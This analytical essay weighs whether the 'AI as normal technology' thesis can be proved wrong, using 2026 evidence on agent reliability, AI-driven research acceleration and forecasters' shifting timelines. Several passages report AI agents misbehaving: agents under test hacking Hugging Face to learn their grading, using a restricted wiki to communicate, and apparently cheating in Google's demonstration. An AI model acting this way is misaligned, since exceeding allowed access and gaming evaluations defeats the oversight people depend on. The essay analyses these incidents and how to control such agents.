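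This had probably not happened by late 2026. In his ICML keynote in July, Narayanan said that agents could currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working automatically, and handling tasks where errors have serious consequences. An assistant that controls someone's inbox and credit card needs all three. He also said he spent about ten hours a week learning new topics and new ways of working with AI, so he was not simply using it "out of the box".

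The absence of such an assistant is only weak evidence for one camp over the other, because both said in their joint statement in Asterisk that they would not be very surprised if AI systems still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They compared AI with a travel agent, who might choose an inconvenient flight but would not book one to London by accident.

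Whether Narayanan himself would want to use the assistant is also a poor test, because he might turn down one that worked perfectly. In the keynote he advised people not to treat agents as black boxes that take an instruction and return a result, because people who did so would gradually give up control. A better measure would be how often ordinary users have to correct their assistants.

Coding agents come much closer to what he described. He told Cotra that he would want to understand what had happened if developers overcame all the barriers within one or two years "even for one application". According to *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 Anthropic article about the company's use of its own models, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so the change took about fifteen months.

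Whether this counts depends on whether the application is writing code or software engineering as a whole. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone can answer for. He estimates that the middle part was only about a third of the work and says AI has not reduced the other two. On that division, agents have overcome most of the barriers to writing code but not to software engineering. He attributes the speed to AI doing best on tasks where a computer can check the result. That is plausible, but he made no exception for such tasks when he answered Cotra.

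### Reliable agents at any price

Cotra also suggested a cheaper experiment. A small team would build an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, but checked everything three times and was too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said he would find such an agent very convincing, because he did not expect costs to remain a barrier for long. But he had seen no sign that more computing power alone could make agents reliable.

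His group at Princeton has since developed ten to twelve measures of reliability, which fall into four groups:

- **Consistency** is whether an agent that completes a task once will complete it every time.
- **Robustness** is whether it still works when its surroundings change slightly.
- **Calibration** is whether it can look back at its work and tell if it succeeded.
- **Operational safety** is whether people can recover from its failures, which they may not be able to do if it has deleted a company's database.

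An accuracy score of 70% doesn't show the first of these properties. An agent with that score might complete the same 70% of tasks every time, in which case a company could safely use it for those, or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, which would make it almost useless without supervision. Narayanan says that none of the agent benchmarks his team looked at distinguished between these two cases.

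The distinction also affects whether Cotra's expensive agent could work. If the second agent's errors were independent, it could attempt each task three times and act on the majority answer, which would raise its success rate from 70% to 78%, or to 92% with eleven attempts. Repetition wouldn't help the first agent, because it would fail at the same tasks each time.

The best direct evidence that the condition has not been met is the group's finding that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. But the group compared ordinary models, whereas Cotra's experiment would give one agent as much time and money as it needed and then count its remaining mistakes. The measurements also predate the models released in autumn 2026.

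Anthropic reports much faster improvement inside the company. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded without needing corrections. The figure measures success rather than consistency, so it doesn't contradict the Princeton results. An agent that falls short on about one task in four is also not reliable in Narayanan's sense.

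A Google demonstration came closer to showing an agent working at length on a difficult task. Google said that a few dozen AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues (2026) point out in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines. Google also did not define human intervention or check whether the agents had copied existing code, and it had rerun the task after agents in an earlier attempt appeared to cheat.

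Even so, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the demonstration adds to mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck, which is a substantial concession. To show that the agents are also reliable, Google would have to repeat the task many times and publish the failures.

### Skills that developers build in the lab

Two of Narayanan's conditions test the claim that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. One is that training in games or simulations transfers well to open-ended tasks. The other is that developers build a real-world skill purely or mostly in the lab. His examples of such skills were driving a car, planning a wedding, and drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. If AI could learn such skills without practising in real organisations, slow adoption would no longer hold back the next round of development.

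The word "mostly" makes the second condition hard to apply. Cotra imagined that an AI system might need ten million real examples to learn a lawyer's job, but only ten thousand if it had first played a huge number of video games. The system would still be learning from real legal work, so a defender could say the speed limit still held. But a few large law firms might supply ten thousand examples within a year. How much real-world data a system needs, and how long that data takes to collect, would be a better test than whether most of its training took place in a lab.

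Transfer is hard to test mainly because outsiders don't know what companies trained their models on. Narayanan suggested using only a phrasebook to teach a model a language that was certainly absent from its training data. He would count human-level fluency as strong evidence of transfer. Cotra knew of a similar study but found it unsatisfying because the model fell well short of fluency.

As an informal test, Narayanan plays rock-paper-scissors with each new model and lets it go first. He wins every time, and when he asks why, the model may say he must be good at reading robot minds. It has not understood that players in a chat take turns instead of moving at once. He said he would change his views if an experiment showed that better reasoning could make up for this poor grasp of context.

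One result from Anthropic shows how performance in a lab can differ from performance elsewhere. In April 2026 the company gave a team of Claude agents the open research problem of whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen both the problem and the scoring.

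Anthropic expects that systems able to automate AI research would have skills that carry over to the rest of science. If those skills carried over without long practice in each field, that would be the kind of transfer Narayanan said would count against his view.

### AI companies that defer to their own systems

In a conversation with Narayanan, Cotra imagined having "magically" deep access to AI companies, including their internal experiments on productivity and logs and surveys of how staff used AI. Narayanan said his views on much of what they had discussed would change substantially if this evidence showed the companies rapidly deferring to AI across very broad areas, with systems working at the level of a team leader, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money.

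That answer is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement, in the same conversation, that effects on the rest of the world would be gradual no matter what happened inside AI companies. Cotra had asked specifically whether evidence from inside the companies would change his view of how suddenly the effects might reach everyone else, and the earlier statement, taken literally, means that no such evidence could count against it. The fairest reading is that the earlier statement is his forecast and the later answer is his condition for revising it. Critics can hold him to that condition as long as he doesn't return to saying that the effects will be gradual no matter what.

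About eighteen months later, outsiders got some of the access Cotra had imagined. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

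METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main evidence was that an index combining scores from many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain.

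The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check much of this themselves. METR's evaluators report in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

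The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He adds that, based on Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear once unreleased models are included, which supports Cotra's view that outsiders might not see it coming.

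METR measured how fast models were improving, whereas Cotra had described how much companies defer to them. Anthropic's own figures bear more directly on deference, and they show a great deal of it in engineering. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, mostly by directing and reviewing Claude's work. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

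Thomas Kwa explains on the forum LessWrong why the number is hard to interpret. If each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit. For example, if engineers had spent half their time on that other work, even instant coding could at most double their output. An eightfold rise means that the other work got faster too, or that engineers now write code that was not worth the effort before. As an example of the second, Anthropic says Claude made more than 800 fixes that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

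Staff estimates point the same way but are weaker evidence. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees in its research teams to compare their output using its Mythos Preview model with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample and question framing, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk.

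Claude's judgement about research has improved too, though people still set the direction. Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had gone off course, and had its models suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

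Narayanan's condition is partly met. Anthropic relies on AI to write most of its code and run many of its experiments, but people still choose the goals and review the code, and their review has become a bottleneck. The published figures don't cover purchasing or large sums of money. Cotra had asked about deference to AI "in really broad domains", and so far it is extensive in only one.

### Has recursive self-improvement begun?

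The guide's footnote about recursive self-improvement includes no date and no estimate of how much more likely the thesis is to be wrong if someone achieves it.

The footnote is hard to apply because the term covers very different achievements. In his keynote, Narayanan described two extremes. At one, a language model proposes many small changes to its own design, tests them automatically and keeps those that work. He called this glorified hyperparameter search (trying out different settings). Researchers have had such systems for years. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of AI researchers worldwide.

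Anthropic's position at the end of 2026 is somewhere in between. The company defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and said in *When AI builds itself* that it was not there yet. Its safety policy has a lower threshold, which Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out in detail. There are two ways to meet it:

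1. A model could take the place of all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.
2. The company could "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. AI must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based the claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold and did not seem close to replacing its research staff, though it called the assessment uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the company's direction.

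The company's earlier reports show that it was already close to the threshold. In August 2026 it told the public that acceleration had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the same document, the company said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. It concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. According to Zinner, though, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

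AI now seems to be speeding up the research that produces better AI, which matters much more for Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis than the difference between 1.97 and 2. METR's work on public models also suggests this. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs and that these skills are getting harder to measure.

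A partial loop should affect the authors' confidence even though nobody has completed a full one. Suppose they thought their view had a 50% chance of being wrong if someone achieved recursive self-improvement within ten years, and a 20% chance otherwise. If the chance of someone achieving it rose from 20% to 50%, the overall chance that they were wrong would rise from 26% to 35%. They may not accept these numbers, but anyone who accepts the footnote and thinks self-improvement has become more likely should have become less confident in the thesis.

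Anthropic's evidence also counts against the guide's claim that the AI community was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor could defend the claim by using the stricter meaning of the term, in which AI replaces the creativity of the whole research community. On Anthropic's definition, the claim looks much less accurate than it did in September 2025.

But none of this shows that effects outside the companies will be sudden, and Anthropic largely agrees with Narayanan on that point. It says recursive self-improvement alone would not immediately change how industry produces things or how societies organise themselves. For example, it says greater intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or allow an election to be held earlier than a constitution permits.

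### Strong AGI within a decade

Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest failure condition is in the joint statement in Asterisk. They agree that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. Counting from publication, the deadline is November 2035. The AI 2027 camp thinks strong AGI is more likely than not by then, so the condition is one that their opponents expect to be met.

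Strong AGI did not exist in December 2026, and Anthropic says its newest model does not seem close to replacing even the company's own research staff. This is weak evidence for the normal-technology view, because both camps had said strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

The wording leaves room for argument about later years because it isn't clear how widely a company would have to use a system before it counted as deployed. If strong AGI worked only on research inside the company that built it, a defender of the thesis could say that nobody had deployed it, even though this is the situation that worries Cotra and the AI Futures Project. The condition would be harder to dispute if it counted internal use as deployment.

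Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AGI is partly a property of its environment causes a similar problem. If a system passed every laboratory test, they could say it was not strong AGI until it had shown the same abilities in ordinary workplaces. That would be a fair request for evidence if they named the workplaces and tasks beforehand.

If strong AGI arrived by 2035, a forecast that transformation would take decades would almost certainly have been wrong about the timing. Calling the framework "no longer useful" rather than "failed" would understate that error, because it would allow someone to say that the framework had been right for its time and had since expired.

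The failure condition expires after 2035. The authors say that their framework might remain helpful if strong AGI came more gradually. But in the same statement they also predicted that for at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI. Strong AGI in 2045 would contradict that prediction, even though it would come too late to meet the failure condition.

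### Attackers and defenders

The condition about cybersecurity concerns what governments should do, not how fast AI spreads. Cotra asked whether there was some level of capability that humanity should not reach without preparations that might take years. Narayanan said he would believe there was if the balance shifted towards attackers as AI improved, because that shift would suggest that beyond some point defenders could not use better systems as effectively as attackers could. He saw no evidence of such a shift in April 2025.

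He wanted to measure the balance with contests between automated attackers and defenders. He based the idea on the Cyber Grand Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran about a decade earlier. Each defender had to protect a complex computer system continuously and respond within seconds. If DARPA or someone else repeated the contest with every new generation of AI, the results would show which side was gaining.

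The evidence from 2026 is less direct. Anthropic says that in the first weeks of its Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. The company says defenders can now find flaws faster than they can repair them.

This helps defenders if they find the flaws first and repair them in time. But an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that adversaries can match the leading models within months. It would be useful to know how many known flaws are still unrepaired when attackers get a comparable model. Without that number, Glasswing doesn't show whether the balance is moving toward attackers or defenders.

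Narayanan made a weaker concession about biological weapons. Cotra asked what he would do if a randomised trial found that AI could talk high school students through making smallpox. He said he could see some version of a pause being warranted if the evidence was compelling and a pause would keep the capability from attackers. He thought a pause would not do that if openly available models were as good as the leading ones. If rivals catch up within months, as he and Kapoor argued in May 2026, a pause could keep the capability from attackers only briefly unless the rivals paused too.

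### Have the authors revised anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor have updated some of their claims about current AI, but they kept the thesis in their main statements of 2026. In May they acknowledged that agents could work for long periods on some tasks. In July, Narayanan told the ICML audience that people should take recursive self-improvement seriously, and he defended the framework except in the case of a future discontinuity. But he also said that companies could achieve recursive self-improvement in the lab without immediately putting people out of work.

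He gave the keynote four months before METR published its findings and Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, so he could not have been responding to either. He spoke about reliability and self-improvement but did not return to the list he had discussed with Cotra. Cotra has since joined METR, and Mowshowitz writes that she took its report to show that Anthropic had already reached the point of dramatic acceleration.

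Narayanan could now say whether Anthropic's use of AI is the kind of deference he agreed would change his mind. If it isn't, he could name what is missing, such as AI systems that choose research goals or control a budget. That would make his general commitment specific enough for METR to check on its next visit.

Narayanan's own group is also working on a test of AI research. It gives agents a budget of a few thousand dollars and a problem that human researchers have already solved, but whose solution is unpublished, so the agents can't look it up. The researchers who spent months on the problem then judge the agents' work. The group chose fairly open-ended problems to test the agents' judgement and creativity. Narayanan thinks AI still lags behind people in creativity, which he calls one of many barriers to humanlike AI. If the agents did well, that would be evidence against his view of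 AI's creativity.

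## Has the thesis moved since April 2025?

By autumn 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had published enough about their thesis for critics to compare earlier and later statements on the same point. Some differences are clarifications, which change the wording but not what would prove the thesis wrong. Others are added commitments, which rule out something the earlier wording allowed, or retreats, which allow something it ruled out. To show that the thesis is a moving target, critics need to find retreats, particularly ones Narayanan and Kapoor have not admitted.

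| Subject | Earlier position | Later position | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | April 2025: the argument holds however fast AI methods improve | July 2026: the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity | Small retreat, not admitted |
| AGI | May 2025: capability belongs to the system, but power depends on its surroundings | November 2025: AGI is a joint property of a system and its environment | Added commitment |
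| Capability needed to transform the economy | September 2025: agents still have thresholds to cross | July 2026: existing AI is capable enough | Added commitment |
| Timing | April 2025: transformation takes decades | November 2025: people outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years | Added commitment |
| Limit of forecasting skill | April 2025: trained people are close to it | September 2025: it moves as data and training improve | Clarification |
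| Why adoption feels fast | Before September 2025: a cognitive bias | September 2025: instant access to new features | Small retreat, admitted |
| Where risks arise | September 2025: when people deploy AI | September 2026: also when companies develop and test it | Retreat, admitted |
| Difficulty of controlling AI | September 2025: not "particularly hard" | September 2026: "not a solved problem" | Retreat, partly admitted |

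Narayanan and Kapoor have mostly committed themselves to more claims about the economy. They have conceded some points on safety and have usually acknowledged doing so. Their position on AI self-improvement is the hardest to classify.

### Self-improvement as an exception

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor held that their argument would apply even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. In the September guide, they explicitly extended this to self-improvement, but conceded in a footnote that self-improvement would make the whole thesis more likely to be wrong. In his ICML keynote the following July, Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as one possible cause. His slides use nearly the same words, so the wording was deliberate.

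A critic can fairly call this a retreat. The thesis used to cover even the fastest progress in AI methods, but now the fastest kind is an exception. The new wording also rules out almost nothing, because any prediction of continuity is correct until continuity ends. Suppose an AI system builds its own successor in 2028, and by 2031 most office jobs have disappeared. The thesis would have failed under the April 2025 wording, but under the keynote's wording a defender could say it was correct until 2028.

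The rest of the keynote supports a milder reading. The exception comes in an outline of the talk, and it may only have told the audience that the first part would assume no sudden takeoff. In the second part, Narayanan argued that self-improvement would probably not cause one. Many people in AI expect AGI and superintelligence to follow almost automatically once AI can improve itself. He called this view "a little bit silly" and distinguished four kinds of progress:

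- AI that builds its own successor
- AI that resembles human intelligence across many abilities
- AI that transforms the economy
- superintelligence

He said none of these implies any of the others. He compared the AI community to explorers sailing to Hawaii, who can use one name for all the islands from far away but need separate names as they get closer.

Narayanan gave a different reason for each gap. A self-improving system would probably make the most progress on qualities a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, and less on creativity, which nobody knows how to test clearly. Economic transformation depends on overcoming barriers outside the lab. Superintelligence would run into limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. For example, chaos theory rules out a precise weather forecast a year ahead, and he thinks a surprising number of tasks have similar limits.

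The argument about creativity is plausible for today's training methods, but a system that improves itself might also find better methods. The weather example is correct, but it doesn't show that designing a computer chip or running a company has a similar limit, or that people are already close to it.

Narayanan drew a firm forecast from these arguments, saying there is "no world in which" something a company does in a lab will put everyone out of work. Shortly afterwards, he added that the future he described was not guaranteed. That caveat was unnecessary unless it describes a real possibility, in which case "no world" is too strong.

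Narayanan's expectations about self-improvement have therefore hardly changed, but a defender now has an excuse that was not available in April 2025. That excuse would protect the framework but not his forecast that no lab milestone would suddenly end people's work. In the imaginary 2028 case, the forecast would still have failed, and critics could hold him to it. He and Kapoor had already made the concession in a footnote before he made it much more visible in the keynote.

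Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding the essay into a book, which they planned to finish in late 2026 and publish in 2027. In the book, they could remove the ambiguity by saying whether the framework covers self-improvement or stops applying when it happens.

### A bolder prediction about automation

In late September 2026, Narayanan responded on Substack to an Anthropic chart showing how far AI had automated the company's work. He predicted that even if AI could do 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs, there would be no discontinuity. People would do the "interstitial" work that connects one task to the next, which is essential but can't be handed over because it is too hard to specify. In a research group, an AI system might run every experiment and write every report, while people noticed that two projects were answering the same question and decided which one to stop.

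His evidence came from software. A year earlier, he wrote, many people had expected that once AI could write nearly all the code, the amount of software would explode and engineers would become obsolete. Many companies have since roughly reached that level of automation. They release software moderately faster and still need engineers, but it is unclear whether users are better off.

This adds a commitment, and it does well by Lakatos's test of whether a revision predicts something new that rivals doubt. The AI 2027 camp expects progress to accelerate dramatically when AI fully automates AI research. If AI took over every research task that people could specify and progress then jumped, Narayanan would have been wrong. He also made the prediction before METR published its findings on Anthropic, which the company had commissioned, as Salvaggio notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive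 Self-Improvement* (2026).

The prediction's weak point is the word "interstitial". If it means whatever work people still do after AI has taken over everything else, there will always be some interstitial work, even if it takes one person an hour a week. The prediction would be much stronger if Narayanan said how many people would still do this work and for how many hours.

In the note, he also relies less on the limits of current AI. In July he had described creativity as one of many barriers to humanlike AI and said there was still a very long way to go. By September, his group's study of AI agents doing open-ended research had found limitations in creativity and judgement. He mentioned this result but chose not to rely on it, because developers might soon overcome those limitations. Someone trying to protect the thesis from criticism would have kept the argument, especially with new evidence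 for it.

### Where is the "general" in general intelligence?

According to the joint statement in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor think any notion of AGI is "a joint property of the system and its environment". An AI system that can open a law firm's files, question its clients and submit documents to a court might do most of a lawyer's job, but it could not do so from a chat window without that access. They therefore think it makes little sense to ask whether the system alone has general intelligence.

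The November wording goes further than their May 2025 distinction between capability and power. Under that distinction, a critic could still ask whether a system in a laboratory was generally capable. That question is harder to ask under the November wording, which places general ability partly outside the system.

But Narayanan and Kapoor tied the new wording to their prediction that nobody will develop strong AGI in a lab. That prediction would be proved wrong if a company trained a system entirely in the lab, put it into fifty unfamiliar workplaces, and found that it learned each job as quickly as the best new employees.

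They also accepted a definition of strong AGI based only on what AI systems can do, and agreed that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. The change therefore commits them to a test more than it helps them avoid one, as long as they judge future systems by the agreed definition.

In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan used the term "AGI" in another way. He said he agreed with one version of the claim that AGI is already here, meaning that existing models are capable enough to transform the economy once people have dealt with the barriers to using them. He expected this to happen over a couple of decades even if the models did not improve. Those models are clearly not strong AGI as the two camps had defined it. The different uses don't contradict each other, but a reader can easily lose track of which kind of AGI he expects and when.

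The claim about existing models is a bigger change than it first appears, because by Narayanan and Kapoor's own reasoning it means their thesis is now under much more stress. In September 2025 they said this would happen once agents crossed certain capability thresholds. Ten months later, Narayanan said that the economic potential was "already there" and that capability was not holding it back.

He partly took this back in the same talk by naming reliability among the remaining barriers. If models stopped improving today, they would also stop becoming more reliable, except where people built better checks around them. He therefore needs to say whether current models are reliable enough for the transformation he expects. If they are, he can't blame slow change in 2035 on a lack of reliability. Otherwise, capability in the ordinary sense is still holding the economy back.

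### From "decades" to fifty years

The original essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts transformative economic and social effects "on the timescale of decades". In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor added that they expected people to outperform the best AI systems in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. This partly met a request the AI Futures Project had made three months earlier. The project had guessed that the pair thought transformative AI was 50 to 100 years away. The new figure fits that guess but comes without a probability.

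The prediction is that people will keep an advantage in many jobs until 2075. Nobody can confirm it before then, but it would be wrong as soon as people lost that advantage, whether that happened in 2032 or 2070. A prediction that AI will outperform people at nearly every job by 2075, by contrast, can't be proved wrong before that year.

The wording leaves two ways to dispute whether the prediction has failed. "Many jobs" could mean half of all jobs or a few dozen specialised ones. It is also unclear whether the people may use AI. In the keynote, Narayanan described a race between people who use AI and AI systems that act alone, and said he thought people could win it. If the 50-year prediction is about that race, it has the same weakness as a forecasting contest in which the human team may consult the bot. The joint statement most naturally refers to people working without AI, and the short-timeline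 forecasters would have little to disagree with in the other reading.

Critics could also ask how the authors can make a prediction for 2075 when they decline to describe 2045. In the same statement, they say no one can reasonably foresee the final stage of a gradual route to strong AGI. The two positions are compatible, since someone can predict that people will still be better than AI at many jobs without knowing what those jobs will be. But after making a prediction for 2075, the authors can't refuse every question about 2045 because it is too far away.

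The keynote's timescale is shorter because it concerns a different change. Narayanan said that a couple of decades from now people will have "fundamentally reorganized work", and that this reorganisation had hardly started, even in software engineering. So he expects work to look very different by the late 2040s, while people are still better than AI at many parts of it. This timescale is more specific than "decades" and consistent with it.

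### Was the forecasting prediction rewritten?

The AI Futures Project objected that evolution gives no reason to expect people to be near the limit of forecasting skill. In the guide published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never meant a fixed limit. Better polling and better training let people forecast elections more accurately, and some of that training might come from research done with AI.

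This is a clarification, because the original essay already counted AI among the tools that make up human ability. The authors also explained what they meant by comparing forecasting with chess, where a computer gains a decisive advantage by examining vast numbers of positions. They think forecasting offers no such advantage, so a trained team with relatively simple software can get almost all the accuracy that the data allow.

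This makes the prediction easier to test. An organiser could give a human team and an AI system the same data, limit the team to simple software, and let the AI system use a thousand times as much computing power as before. If the AI system then pulled far ahead, the explanation would be wrong. The authors could not defend it by saying that the team could have used the AI system too, because they claim that the extra computation adds little.

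### What have the authors admitted getting wrong?

Their first clear admission of a mistake came in the guide, which corrected their explanation of why AI adoption feels so fast. They now attribute the feeling to instant access instead of a cognitive bias. The correction implies a new prediction that they do not spell out but that a survey could check. If instant access causes the feeling, employees should feel less rushed at a company that introduces AI tools one department at a time than at one that gives everyone all the tools on the same day, even if both groups end up using them equally.

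Kapoor and Narayanan made more serious admissions in September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents. Hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing had got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was grading them. Other agents had used an old wiki to communicate with each other, although this was restricted. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that in their original essay they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test AI, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

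The first mistake affects the core of the thesis. A year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had restated that core in a single paragraph, which included the claim that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, "not when it is developed". But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, not working in a product. Narayanan and Kapoor could have protected the claim by calling any internet access deployment. Instead, they admitted the oversight, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the thesis were a moving target. The admission doesn't affect their economic argument, because a company still can't transform an industry with a system it only tests.

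The second mistake weakens their reasons for expecting people to stay in control. In his 2025 debate with Kokotajlo, Narayanan expected careful oversight to make business sense. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to avoid hacking another company, but according to Kapoor and Narayanan it still didn't use known methods that would have prevented the attack. They now want lawmakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how companies organise their safety work.

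Their view of the technical problem has also changed. In the guide, they wrote that controlling AI without first aligning it (training it to share human values) didn't seem particularly hard and needed no scientific breakthrough. In September 2026, they described control as unsolved and said people would keep control of more capable agents only with enough investment, including research into better methods. They remain cautiously optimistic, and an unsolved problem can still be fairly easy, but someone who read only the guide would have expected that control would take much less work.

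Narayanan has also moved on policy. In his note later that month, he wrote that fully closed-loop self-improvement is where human control could break down, and that it would be a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. The guide had advised people to worry less about how fast companies develop AI and to concentrate on deployment. A rule against closed-loop research would restrict development before anyone had been harmed. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan listed restricting an activity because of expected harm as one mark of an extraordinary government measure. His proposal brings him closer to the people he used to disagree with.

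One change has gone unacknowledged. In November 2025, both camps agreed in Asterisk that before strong AGI, AI would not be able to work autonomously for long periods. By May 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues accepted that there was mounting evidence of agents doing so on certain kinds of tasks. The two statements conflict less because the later one covers only certain tasks, and the mistake doesn't favour either side because the AI 2027 camp had also signed the earlier one. A public list of predictions and results would have caught the mistake.

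### Do the safety revisions predict anything?

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the incidents of 2026 also confirmed their continuity hypothesis, that dangerous behaviour will appear in mild forms before it becomes catastrophic. The agents had done little serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted strongly. Narayanan had discussed the hypothesis in April 2025, so the prediction predates the incidents.

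This is weaker support than they suggest. People can only count the incidents they discover, so agents that hide well are likely to be missing from the list. The joint statement says that AI systems will often be misaligned in ways that evaluations don't detect. The incidents therefore show that some warnings come early, which the short-timeline forecasters could also have expected, but not that every serious danger will come with a warning.

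The explanation for the surprise in cybersecurity is more useful. The authors say they had underplayed jaggedness, the tendency of AI to be far better at some tasks than at others. Jaggedness alone could explain any surprise, but they add that hacking has unusual properties that let agents do it by themselves. If that is right, agents that escape control over the next few years should mostly cause harm through computer networks, and much less often through biology or other work that needs people and equipment. A serious biological incident caused by an agent acting alone would count against this explanation.

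They also claim that extra money will reduce these risks more if companies spend it on control than on alignment, which many AI safety researchers would dispute. Suppose some companies put most of their new safety budget into isolating and monitoring agents, while others put it into training agents to behave well. If agents of similar ability then broke out as often at both, the claim would look wrong. The authors could still answer that the first group had not invested enough, so they would need to say in advance which precautions count as adequate.

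## Are the forecasters open to the same charge?

*AI 2027* gives dates and probabilities, so the charge of committing to nothing doesn't fit it. Its critics complain that the predicted date keeps getting later. Around the start of 2026, The Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity, and several other outlets ran similar stories.

### How have the dates moved?

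A forecaster's median for strong AGI is the date by which he thinks it has a 50% chance of existing. In the seven months after publication, three of the authors moved their medians to dates two to four years later. Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved theirs part of the way back toward their original dates.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Larsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 |
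| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | Not given |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Not given |

The first two rows come from the joint statement in Asterisk. The January figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which uses a very similar definition of AGI. The April figures apply the shift of about a year and a half that the project reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

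The forecasters gave reasons for each move. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median to a later date after he and his colleagues corrected errors in their model and METR found that AI tools had slowed programmers down. In April 2026, the group moved its dates earlier because coding agents had improved faster than it expected.

The newspapers made the delay look bigger than it was. They compared 2027, which had been the forecasters' single most likely year, with later medians or with the output of a new model. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out.

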